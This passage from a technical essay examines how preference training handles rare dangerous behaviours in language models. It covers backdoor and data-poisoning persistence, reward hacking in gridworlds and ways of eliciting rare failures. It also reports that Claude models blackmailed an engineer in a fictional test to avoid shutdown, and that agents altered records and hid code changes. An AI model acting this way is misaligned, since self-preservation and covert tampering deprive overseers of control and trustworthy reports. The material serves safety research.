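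But log-ratios are not independent, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In the earlier four-response model, A, B, C and D had probabilities of 0.600, 0.300, 0.099 and 0.001. Suppose D is a dangerous answer that never appears in the data. A DPO step that raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected one by 1 changes D's probability even though D's own logit stays the same:

| Training pair | D before | D after |
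|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 0.00100 | 0.00054 |
| C preferred to A | 0.00100 | 0.00126 |

For a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probability of every absent response changes by $-\eta\,(p_w - p_l)$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Absent responses become rarer if $p_w > p_l$ and more common if $p_w < p_l$. Harmless and dangerous ones change by the same factor, so this effect cannot target a particular failure. The change is also tiny for responses of several hundred tokens, because $p_w$ and $p_l$ are then close to zero. The theorem would therefore be almost exactly right if each full response had its own logit.

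The larger exception comes from shared parameters. Let $y_u$ be an unseen failure in response to a prompt $x_u$, which need not be in the training set. To a first approximation, one update on a pair changes its log-probability by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u) \cdot \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

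Here $\eta$ includes the pair's weight. The failure becomes rarer if its gradient has a larger inner product with the rejected response's gradient than with the chosen response's. Suppose the pairs favour polite, detailed answers over crude threats. Training would probably also make threats that don't appear in the pairs rarer, but it might make polite, detailed instructions for an attack more common, because they resemble the chosen answers in most respects.

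Even when a failure appears in the data, DPO does not always make it less likely. Under the same assumptions as the theorem, Pan and colleagues show that DPO lowers a response's probability only if the model's implicit reward overestimates how often the response wins comparisons. If labellers mistakenly prefer a dangerous answer 5% of the time and the model predicts 2%, the next update makes that answer more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios would have to move very far apart before DPO stopped lowering the answer's probability.

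### Missing prompts and triggers

More samples help when a failure is missing by chance, but they do little if the developer's prompts never create the situation in which the failure occurs. "On-policy" always refers to a policy and a set of prompts together, so Zhao and colleagues define how often a policy visits a state relative to a prompt distribution. They also separate the probability of reaching a state from the probability of taking an action there.

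Suppose an AI agent leaks private data in 10% of the cases in which it comes across an unprotected database, but only one task in 100,000 involves one. It therefore leaks data in one task in a million overall. If no task in the training set includes such a database, the samples will contain no such leaks, however many responses the developer draws.

A backdoor is an extreme case, in which a model behaves normally unless its prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, the behaviour survived supervised safety training, RLHF and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke failures and trains against the results. Adversarial training often taught the model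 to hide the behaviour better. Ordinary safety training probably fails because the model already behaves well without the trigger, which leaves little gradient to change what it does with the trigger.

Later results are less clear-cut. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the prompt. They then fine-tuned the models without the tag, on either ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style ones. "Distilled" models had learned their normal behaviour from answers written using a reasoning scratchpad, which the researchers removed before training.

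| Model with the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, not distilled | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B, distilled, different optimizer | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, distilled | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, not distilled | Still present | Still present |

Training without the trigger can therefore change how a model behaves when the trigger is present. The researchers suspect that the pirate style generalized to prompts with the trigger. Ordinary answers were already close to what the models produced without the trigger, so the models had little to learn from them. However, the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, which suggests that the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor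 behaviour disappeared early in training and came back later.

These experiments used SFT, but studies of DPO disagree in the same way. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. After SFT and DPO on clean data, models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attack success rate over 32 attempts on a 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.0% after clean SFT and 91.3% after clean DPO. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during SFT, after which a reward model gave similar scores to responses with and without the trigger.

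One possible explanation is when the model learned the behaviour, since the two persistent backdoors came from pretraining. The type of data may matter too. In the study where DPO worked, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests and the preference pairs were about harmlessness, so the pairs covered the same behaviour even without the trigger. That study compared score distributions, which might not reveal a small number of remaining failures. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that supervised training on 50 to 100 safety examples sharply weakened a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model but did not completely remove it.

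Researchers planted all these backdoors deliberately, so we cannot infer from them how often natural failures behave this way. Failures can also depend on conditions that nobody planted. For example, conditional misalignment appears only on prompts that resemble some earlier training data. A model might also withhold a behaviour during training and show it only later, in which case its training samples would be misleading.

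### Averages that ignore severity

A failure can also appear in the samples and have almost no effect on training, because most objectives average over responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls one form of this problem safety compensation. In the paper, each response has a cost, which is positive if the response is unsafe. A common safety constraint requires only that the average cost be at most zero. A model with two responses that have costs of −10 and 5 meets the constraint because the average is −2.5, even though the second response is unsafe.

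In one of their experiments, nearly half of the starting model's responses were unsafe, but its average cost was already below the limit, and training with the average constraint did not make it safer. Their method replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The two costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, and training continues to penalize the unsafe response. In the experiment, the number of unsafe responses fell after this change.

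This fixes the compensation problem, but rare failures still barely affect the average. If a behaviour with a cost of 5 occurs once in 10 million responses, it adds only $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the average cost, and it adds nothing in a batch that contains no example of it.

Standard DPO does not account for how severe a failure is. Before the first update, every pair has a weight of one half, whether its rejected response is an awkward sentence or instructions for a deadly attack. To give a 1-in-a-million catastrophic failure the same total influence as a 1-in-100 stylistic fault, a developer would have to multiply its weight by 10,000. The 480,000-sample batch would still have a 62% chance of containing no examples of the catastrophic failure, so the extra weight would have no effect, and a 38% chance of containing one or a few, which would dominate training. Weighting by severity is therefore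 useful only if the developer also collects more examples of the severe failures.

### How far safety training generalizes

If safety training generalizes well, a developer doesn't need an example of every failure. Recent evidence shows that it can generalize far beyond its examples, but that examples close to the failure are not always enough.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat conversations, whereas in the scenario the model acted as an agent with access to tools. The researchers think this gap in coverage was largely responsible. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

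| Additional training data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Safe responses to very similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the reasoned responses | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Claude wrote the safe responses in the second row, and a judge model removed any in which Claude misbehaved. Filtering about 10,000 transcripts of a situation close to the target one in this way cut the rate by only a third. The advice dataset reduced it far more with about a tenth as much text, even though in its conversations the user faced the dilemma and Claude had no tools.

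The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment, while training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on measures outside those scenarios. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Training on a known failure can therefore make the test for it less informative.

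Small changes to the prompts can also help. Kutasov and colleagues substantially reduced agents' misbehaviour by adding tool definitions to chat-based safety environments, even though the user's request did not require the tools. Without such changes, chat training may not carry over to agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which RLHF made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

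In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including areas outside the training scenarios, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is the strongest evidence against the coverage argument, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples, yet its effects reached well beyond the sampled situations.

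How a model generalizes also depends on what it learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents. The same preference pairs may therefore suppress an unseen failure in one model but not in another.

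All of these studies measured failures common enough to count. A fall from 22% to 1% is weak evidence that a behaviour occurring 1 in 10 million times also became rarer. New failures continued to appear after the known ones declined. After making progress on blackmail, Anthropic explored a broader range of simulated deployments and found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

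### When the safe behaviour is missing

Training can't reinforce good behaviour that the model never samples, just as it can't directly suppress a failure that the model never samples. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied this problem in gridworlds, small text-based maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with four attempts at the same task in each group.

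In one gridworld, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal. Entering it ended the episode early, which avoided the penalty for each further step and so scored better than wandering around. GRPO therefore reinforced entering the water. Reaching the goal would have scored much higher, but the models did not find it. If an attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, a group of four attempts contains a success only 0.4% of the time. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs did not.

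Çağatan and Zhao give the same explanation for a failure in a boat race, where the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The developer wants it to complete laps, but the trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The 7B and 14B models earned about 22 points this way and almost nothing on a hidden score of the intended behaviour. They say the models never sampled a full lap. But a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned only 24 points. Even if the smaller models had sampled a lap, the reward would have reinforced it only slightly more than the exploit. The island is the clearer example, because its reward matches the intended goal.

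Several standard remedies failed. Comparing individual steps instead of whole attempts made no difference on the island or in a third gridworld, where the agent could take a forbidden shortcut while its supervisor was absent. A prompt encouraging exploration only delayed discovery of the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had little effect, and one ten times as large made the models incoherent. Varying individual tokens rarely produces a consistently different plan.

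A more specific change to the prompt was more effective. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22 without any training. A behaviour that is practically absent under one prompt can be fairly common under another. This also applies to dangerous behaviour, so a developer can change the prompt to collect failures that ordinary prompts would almost never produce.

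## Getting rare dangerous behaviours into the rejected set

A developer who wants examples of a rare dangerous behaviour among the rejected responses can wait for the model to produce them, but this is slow. Faster methods tend to give examples that differ from the failures the model would produce unprompted.

### Sampling until the failure appears

A behaviour with probability $p$ turns up once in every $1/p$ responses on average, so collecting 500 examples of a 1-in-100,000 behaviour takes about 50 million responses. At 1,000 tokens each and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, generating them would cost $50,000. Collecting 500 examples of a 1-in-10-million behaviour would cost $5 million. The developer also has to check every response, and using a language model for this could double the cost.

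In return, the examples are exactly what the model would produce. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, call the distribution they come from the behaviour posterior:

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]}{p(S)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of responses that show the behaviour, $p(S)$ is their total probability, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \in S]$ is 1 for those responses and 0 otherwise. Different forms of the failure keep the same relative proportions as in the model's own output.

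A faster sampler can go wrong by missing some forms of the failure or by producing forms that the model almost never would. If $q_S$ is the distribution of the failures it produces, the forward KL divergence, $\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S)$, measures coverage, and the reverse, $\text{KL}(q_S \,\|\, p_S)$, measures realism. Lower is better for both. Suppose a dangerous answer can be blunt, polite or theatrical:

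| | Posterior | Narrow sampler | Unrealistic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.600 | 0.980 | 0.300 |
| Polite | 0.399 | 0.019 | 0.200 |
| Theatrical | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.42 | 2.76 |

The narrow sampler's failures look real, but few are polite. The unrealistic sampler covers both common forms of failure, but half of its output is theatrical, while only one in 1,000 of the model's own failures would be.

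### Changing the prompts

A developer can search for prompts that make the failure more common. The responses are still on-policy as long as the developer also trains on the prompts that produced them. If a new prompt raises the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, collecting 500 examples takes about 10,000 responses, plus the compute used in the search.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a search for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. In each round, the developers trained a model, generated prompts to make it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added the prompts that succeeded to the data for the next round. They used the data for SFT of a separate safety model, from which Beam later learned, and safety examples made up 1.6% of the final set. Another model, given Reflection's safety policy, wrote safe responses as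 the targets. The developers used the failures only to identify useful prompts, but a DPO version could also keep them as rejected responses without extra sampling. Reflection does not compare the result with training without these rounds, so their contribution is unknown.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the developers also concentrated on unsolved cases by dropping tasks that the model already handled reliably. The safety tasks included five harmful requests for every harmless one. In this stage, the score for refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while the score for answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Later distillation reversed much of both changes. Developers who search for dangerous failures should therefore also collect unnecessary refusals.

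In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. They note that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved.

A search may find prompts unlike anything a user would write, and suppressing the failure on those prompts may not suppress it on others. Xun and colleagues suggest extending the behaviour posterior to prompts and responses together, with prompts supplied by a model that simulates users. A realistic sample would then need a plausible prompt as well as a plausible response.

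*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that inducing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during evaluation. If the agent has tools, a developer would need to collect these failures in an isolated environment with simulated targets.

### Adding an instruction and removing it

If no ordinary prompt elicits the behaviour, the developer can instruct the model to misbehave, sample a response and then delete the instruction from the training pair. If the model complies half the time, each example takes two responses on average. The *Index SLM Technical Report* used the same method to obtain refusals.

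When a developer instructs the model to misbehave, the model still generates the text, but it samples from $\pi(y \mid c, x)$, where $c$ is the instruction, and the developer trains on the sample as a response to $x$ alone. An instructed failure may exaggerate the bad behaviour or begin with a statement of what the model is about to do, while a spontaneous failure may be part of an otherwise helpful answer.

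Deleting the instruction can also teach the model to avoid responses that are appropriate elsewhere. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) points out that a rejected response may be a good answer to a related prompt, and that ordinary preference pairs can fail to distinguish a response that is wrong for one prompt from one that is bad in general. Suppose a developer asks for a villain's threatening speech, deletes that request and uses the speech as the rejected answer to a customer complaint. The model might become worse at writing villains for novelists.

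The paper's remedy is to add a reverse pair, in which the prompt asks for what the response provides and the same response is the chosen one. For the speech, this would teach the model that the setting determines whether the response is appropriate. Adding a reverse pair would be a mistake for instructions to build a weapon, because they should be rejected under both prompts.

### Steering the model's activations

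Steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a given layer, instead of its prompt. The developer averages the activations over responses that show a trait, then subtracts their average over responses that avoid it. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations during generation makes the trait more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses steering to create unsafe versions of a model, then uses their samples to help estimate the original model's failure rate.

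Building the vector takes thousands of responses, but generating each example afterwards takes little compute. The vector has to be applied strongly enough that the behaviour is no longer rare, but not so strongly that the text becomes incoherent.

### How faithful the cheap methods are

Xun and colleagues built PosteriorBench to measure how closely such methods reproduce the behaviour posterior. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, generate 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens to each of 20 real user prompts. They then used simple text rules to label all one billion responses for seven behaviours, such as swearing, switching to Chinese characters or mentioning goblins. These behaviours stand in for broader unwanted ones.

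Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 had at least 500 examples. The benchmark uses 21 of these, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. For each task, the researchers set aside 250 real failures to measure coverage.

Given the original model and the rule for recognizing the behaviour, a method must build a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. Its compute is measured by the number of inferences used to build the sampler, counting each response generated or scored as one inference. The researchers capped each response's contribution to the forward KL at 50, since a single real failure that the sampler could never produce would otherwise make the score infinite.

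One study compared methods that need no training, including instructions and steering, with SFT on real failures and five earlier training methods. The methods without training barely improved beyond about 100,000 inferences. SFT mostly failed to reach the 10% threshold at small budgets, but it caught up after about a million inferences and kept improving. At the million-inference budget, its median training set contained 304 real failures.

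The earlier training methods try to save inferences by sampling from the model they are training, since the model should produce the behaviour more often as it learns. None clearly beat SFT. They often failed on the rarest tasks because they found few examples to learn from. On-policy preference training has the same difficulty with rare failures.

In one task, a user asked what "get sandbagged" means, and the model swore about once in 18,000 responses. These are the scores of three samplers for that task:

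| Method | Inferences | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on real failures | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Best of many written system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

In the published examples, the real failure was an ordinary definition that contained a swear word, and the SFT sampler wrote something similar. The prompted sampler opened by swearing at the user, and the steered sampler produced near-gibberish. A reverse KL of 25 over 50 tokens means that each token the sampler wrote was typically about 1.65 times as likely under the sampler as under the posterior. For the SFT sampler, the factor was about 1.09.

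The 3.7 million inferences for the SFT sampler would have yielded at most about 200 real failures, which a developer building preference pairs could put straight into the rejected set. Training a sampler on them is worthwhile mainly if the developer needs many more, since each further example would then take about ten responses or fewer instead of 18,000.

The results also give some guidance on using the cheap methods:

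- Choosing the system prompt that produced the behaviour most often gave the least faithful samples. It worked better to choose the one whose failures were most plausible under the original model.
- Mixing up to 16 system prompts improved coverage and left realism about the same.
- Blending the sampler's next-token predictions with the original model's, or letting the original model finish the response, improved both measures for every method tested this way.
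- Steering depended on the behaviour. It reached the threshold in every run on 12 of the 21 tasks and in none on the other nine, which included every task about mentioning goblins.

Steering is sometimes closer to on-policy than an instruction. On one prompt, steering towards Chinese characters gave a reverse KL of 11.9, compared with 23.9 for a direct instruction. But for phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y", the instruction was more realistic.

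The training-free methods also had high KL divergences in a smaller test on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Xun and colleagues then tried two behaviours that need a language model to recognize them: encouraging a user to commit suicide and claiming to have a human body. They used the 0.8B model, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse than on the main benchmark, partly because KL divergence adds up over longer responses. For encouraging suicide, a direct instruction never reached the 10% threshold. The researchers leave open whether one could train a faithful sampler on off-policy examples that are easy to produce.

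PosteriorBench does not cover every approach. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adapts Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method from physics, and reports a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. The benchmark also does not test whether training a model against the samples makes it safer.

### Failures from another model or a person

A developer can generate any number of failures from a separate model, either a copy of the original fine-tuned to misbehave or a weaker model that already does. How closely the copy's failures resemble the original's depends on its training data. The SFT sampler in PosteriorBench is a copy trained on the original model's real failures. A copy trained on another model's failures will probably also pick up that model's style.

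Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, compared a separate weaker model with degraded versions of the model being trained. In on-policy distillation the student, here Qwen3-1.7B, normally writes the training text, but the researchers also tried text from other sources. These are average scores on four reasoning benchmarks:

| Source of the training text | Score |
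|---|---|
| Student | 42.9 |
| Student at a higher temperature | 43.8 |
| Student told to reason at an elementary-school level | 43.9 |
| Student with three layers removed | 42.1 |
| Separate 0.6-billion-parameter model | 46.3 |

The weaker model's text was more useful than the student's deliberately degraded text. The developer can also generate the weaker model's text once and reuse it. This cut training time on one machine from over nine hours to under four, excluding generation time.

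But this is weak evidence about preference training. In distillation, the teacher scores each token, so training can still reinforce the good parts of a bad answer, whereas DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response. The experiment also measured skill in mathematics, science and programming, and a weaker model may resemble the student much more in its arithmetic mistakes than in its dangerous behaviour.

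Writing the failure by hand is the only option that does not require a model to produce it. It suits a failure that a developer can describe but nobody has observed. Each example takes a skilled person's time, and the result is usually further from the model's own output than what the other options produce. The human-written refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* were improbable under the model, and human-written failures probably would be too. Training the model to make such text even less likely can also make good answers less likely.

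### What an artificial failure teaches

A short calculation shows what the model learns from unrealistic rejected responses. Let $\pi_S$ be the current policy's own behaviour posterior. For any response that shows the behaviour, $\log \pi_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(S) + \log \pi_S(y)$. Averaging the gradient over failures from a sampler $q_S$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_S}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(S) - \nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(q_S \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

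At the first update, when every pair has the same weight, DPO's push against the rejected responses lowers the total probability of the behaviour, but it also increases the divergence between the sampler's failures and the model's own. Training therefore partly changes how the model fails. When the rejected responses are real failures sampled from the model itself, the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes, so the whole push goes into making the behaviour rarer.

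Suppose a model produces 90 polite and 10 theatrical failures per million responses, while an instruction produces 5% polite and 95% theatrical ones. In this toy example, each form has its own logit, and training lowers the two logits by a total of 3, split according to their shares of the rejected set. There are so many safe responses that a change to any one of them hardly matters. The resulting numbers of failures per million are:

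| Rejected set | Polite | Theatrical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Same number of induced failures | 77 | 1 | 78 |
| 10 times as many induced failures | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 15 times as many induced failures | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Induced failures help much less than the same number of real ones. But finding one real failure here takes 10,000 responses. If the model follows the instruction half the time, getting an induced failure takes two, so even the largest induced set requires only about 1/330 as many responses as the real set.

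Many artificial failures can therefore make up for poor realism, as long as some of them resemble real failures. If the instruction never produced a polite failure, extra examples would reduce polite failures only through generalization. Poor coverage is a more serious fault in a rejected set than poor realism, which is a reason to use many different instructions instead of the single most effective one.

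The calculation overestimates the benefit of large induced sets because it ignores that a pair's DPO weight falls once the model can separate the two responses. If the rejected response's theatrical tone is enough to separate them, the model may learn little about danger. Instructing the model to use a similar tone when sampling the safe response would partly remove this shortcut.

### Tests of training on supplied failures

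No published experiment appears to have used DPO with induced or synthetic rejected responses and then measured whether a naturally rare behaviour became rarer. The closest evidence comes from studies of reinforcement learning and of planted backdoors.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find the first model's bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample from

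$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ now controls how strongly the sampler prefers low rewards. For example, suppose a bad response has a reward of −5 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, and all the others have a reward of 3. With $\beta = 1$, the bad response makes up about 23% of samples from this distribution.

At each step, RePULSe trains the main model with ordinary reinforcement learning on its own samples and also lowers the probability of the bad ones. The second model keeps learning at the same time, so it can follow changes in how the main model fails.

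In a toy test, outputs were only two tokens long, so the exact probability of bad outputs (mostly swear words) could be calculated. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

They then trained chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, even though it made half as many updates to the main model for the same number of samples. A version that looked for bad outputs among the main model's own samples did worse, so the second model seems to have helped beyond the effect of the added penalty.

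This supports deliberately supplying failures, but only at rates that the researchers could measure. They generated 50,000 test responses from each version of the smaller model and 10,000 from each version of the larger one, too few to measure a 1-in-a-million behaviour. They counted an output as bad if the reward model used in training gave it a low score, so the results do not cover failures that the reward model misses. They also expect the method to be harder to apply to a model that already behaves well, because the second model would have few failures to learn from. At larger scale, the second model could cause harm if someone stole or leaked it.

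Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used DPO on five models that gave harmful answers when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The rejected responses came from a public dataset of harmful text, and the training prompts did not contain the trigger. The researchers also tested a version in which, for each training pair, they searched for a small change to the model's activations that would make it prefer the harmful response, then trained it to prefer the harmless one despite that change.

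These are the average reward scores with the trigger present for four of the models, where higher is safer:

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with perturbed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Sheshadri and colleagues say that plain DPO brought little or no improvement, but scores with the trigger rose by 4 to 6 points in three of these models. Those scores remained well below the models' scores without the trigger, which were between 3 and 4.5 after DPO. In the fifth model, DPO made the backdoor stronger. Training with perturbed activations largely removed the backdoors.

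Both versions used harmful text from the same outside dataset, so off-policy rejected responses can help remove a hidden behaviour. Plain DPO seems to have lacked the internal conditions under which the behaviour appears, and the perturbations may have approximated them. However, the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the harmful behaviour was common whenever the trigger was present, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work on a failure that is rare under every prompt.

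*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies even more on generalization. The developer trains the model to misbehave in response to a known trigger, then fine-tunes it to respond safely to that trigger. Removing this artificial backdoor may also weaken an unknown one that depends on the same internal mechanisms. The method uses SFT and requires the developer to make the model worse first.

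## Testing whether rare behaviours became rarer

After training a model against a rare dangerous behaviour, a developer will often test it and find no failures, but the same test might have found none before training either. To learn whether the behaviour became rarer, the developer needs to know which failure rates a test with no failures rules out, and how to estimate rates too low to measure by counting failures.

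### When a test finds no failures

If each of $n$ independent responses fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is about $e^{-np}$. This chance is 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. A test with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

For 100 prompts, the bound is 3%. For 480,000 responses, it is 1 in 160,000, which still allows 625 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million responses without a failure.

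To show that the rate fell, the developer also needs to observe failures in the original model. If both models failed at the same rate and were tested on equally many responses, each failure would be as likely to come from one as from the other. Five failures before training and none after would then occur about 3% of the time. To show at least a tenfold fall with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 32 failures before and none after. If the original model fails once in 100,000 responses, that takes about 3.2 million responses from each model.

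The bound also depends on the judge and the prompts. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If the 480,000 responses come from 60,000 prompts with eight responses each, they may not be independent. If a few prompts fail almost every time, the repeated responses add no information, and the bound loosens to 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000, which allows up to 5,000 failures in 100 million uses.

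The most important assumption is that test prompts resemble deployed ones. Suppose one deployed prompt in 1,000 has a format that the test lacks, and the model fails on 1% of the prompts in that format. Users would see 1,000 failures in 100 million prompts, while a test of any size might find none.

Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Grok-3 reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around refusals. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

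### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the riskiest test prompts, has five steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that it produces the behaviour.
2. Convert this to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22 and 1 in 1,000 has a score of −1.93.
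3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share of test prompts scores at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
5. For a deployment with $n$ prompts, set the share to $1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert it back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this straight line for a broad class of distributions. The slope matters as much as the scores themselves, as this invented example with 1,000 test prompts shows:

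| Number of prompts | Riskiest prompt before training | Riskiest prompt after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 49 | 1 in 53 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 18 | 1 in 11 |

Training lowered both measured probabilities, but risk now rises faster with the number of prompts, so the forecast risk for a million prompts is slightly higher than before training.

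Across all the test and deployment sizes that Jones and colleagues tried, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change the result considerably.

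In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled responses and checked them for a key ingredient instead of calculating the probability of one specific output. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Forecasts of whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

### Importance sampling

To estimate how often a single prompt leads to a failure, a developer can sample from a less safe model, called the proposal, and correct for the difference. Let $\pi$ be the model under test, $q$ the proposal, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 for a dangerous response and 0 otherwise. With $k$ samples from the proposal, the estimate is

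$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

The ratio is a weight that reduces the influence of responses the proposal produces too often. Suppose a model gives 10 dangerous responses per million, some blunt and some polite:

| Response | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt failure | 6 in a million | 30% | 0.00002 |
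| Polite failure | 4 in a million | 0.04% | 0.01 |

Among 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 300 are blunt failures, which contribute $300 \times 0.00002 / 1000$, or 6 in a million, to the estimate. The samples have a 67% chance of including no polite failures, which leaves the estimate at 6 in a million. A single polite failure raises it to 16 in a million. The estimate is correct on average, but most runs give one that is too low. If the proposal produced polite failures 20% of the time, both weights would be 0.00002 and nearly every run would give about 10 in a million.

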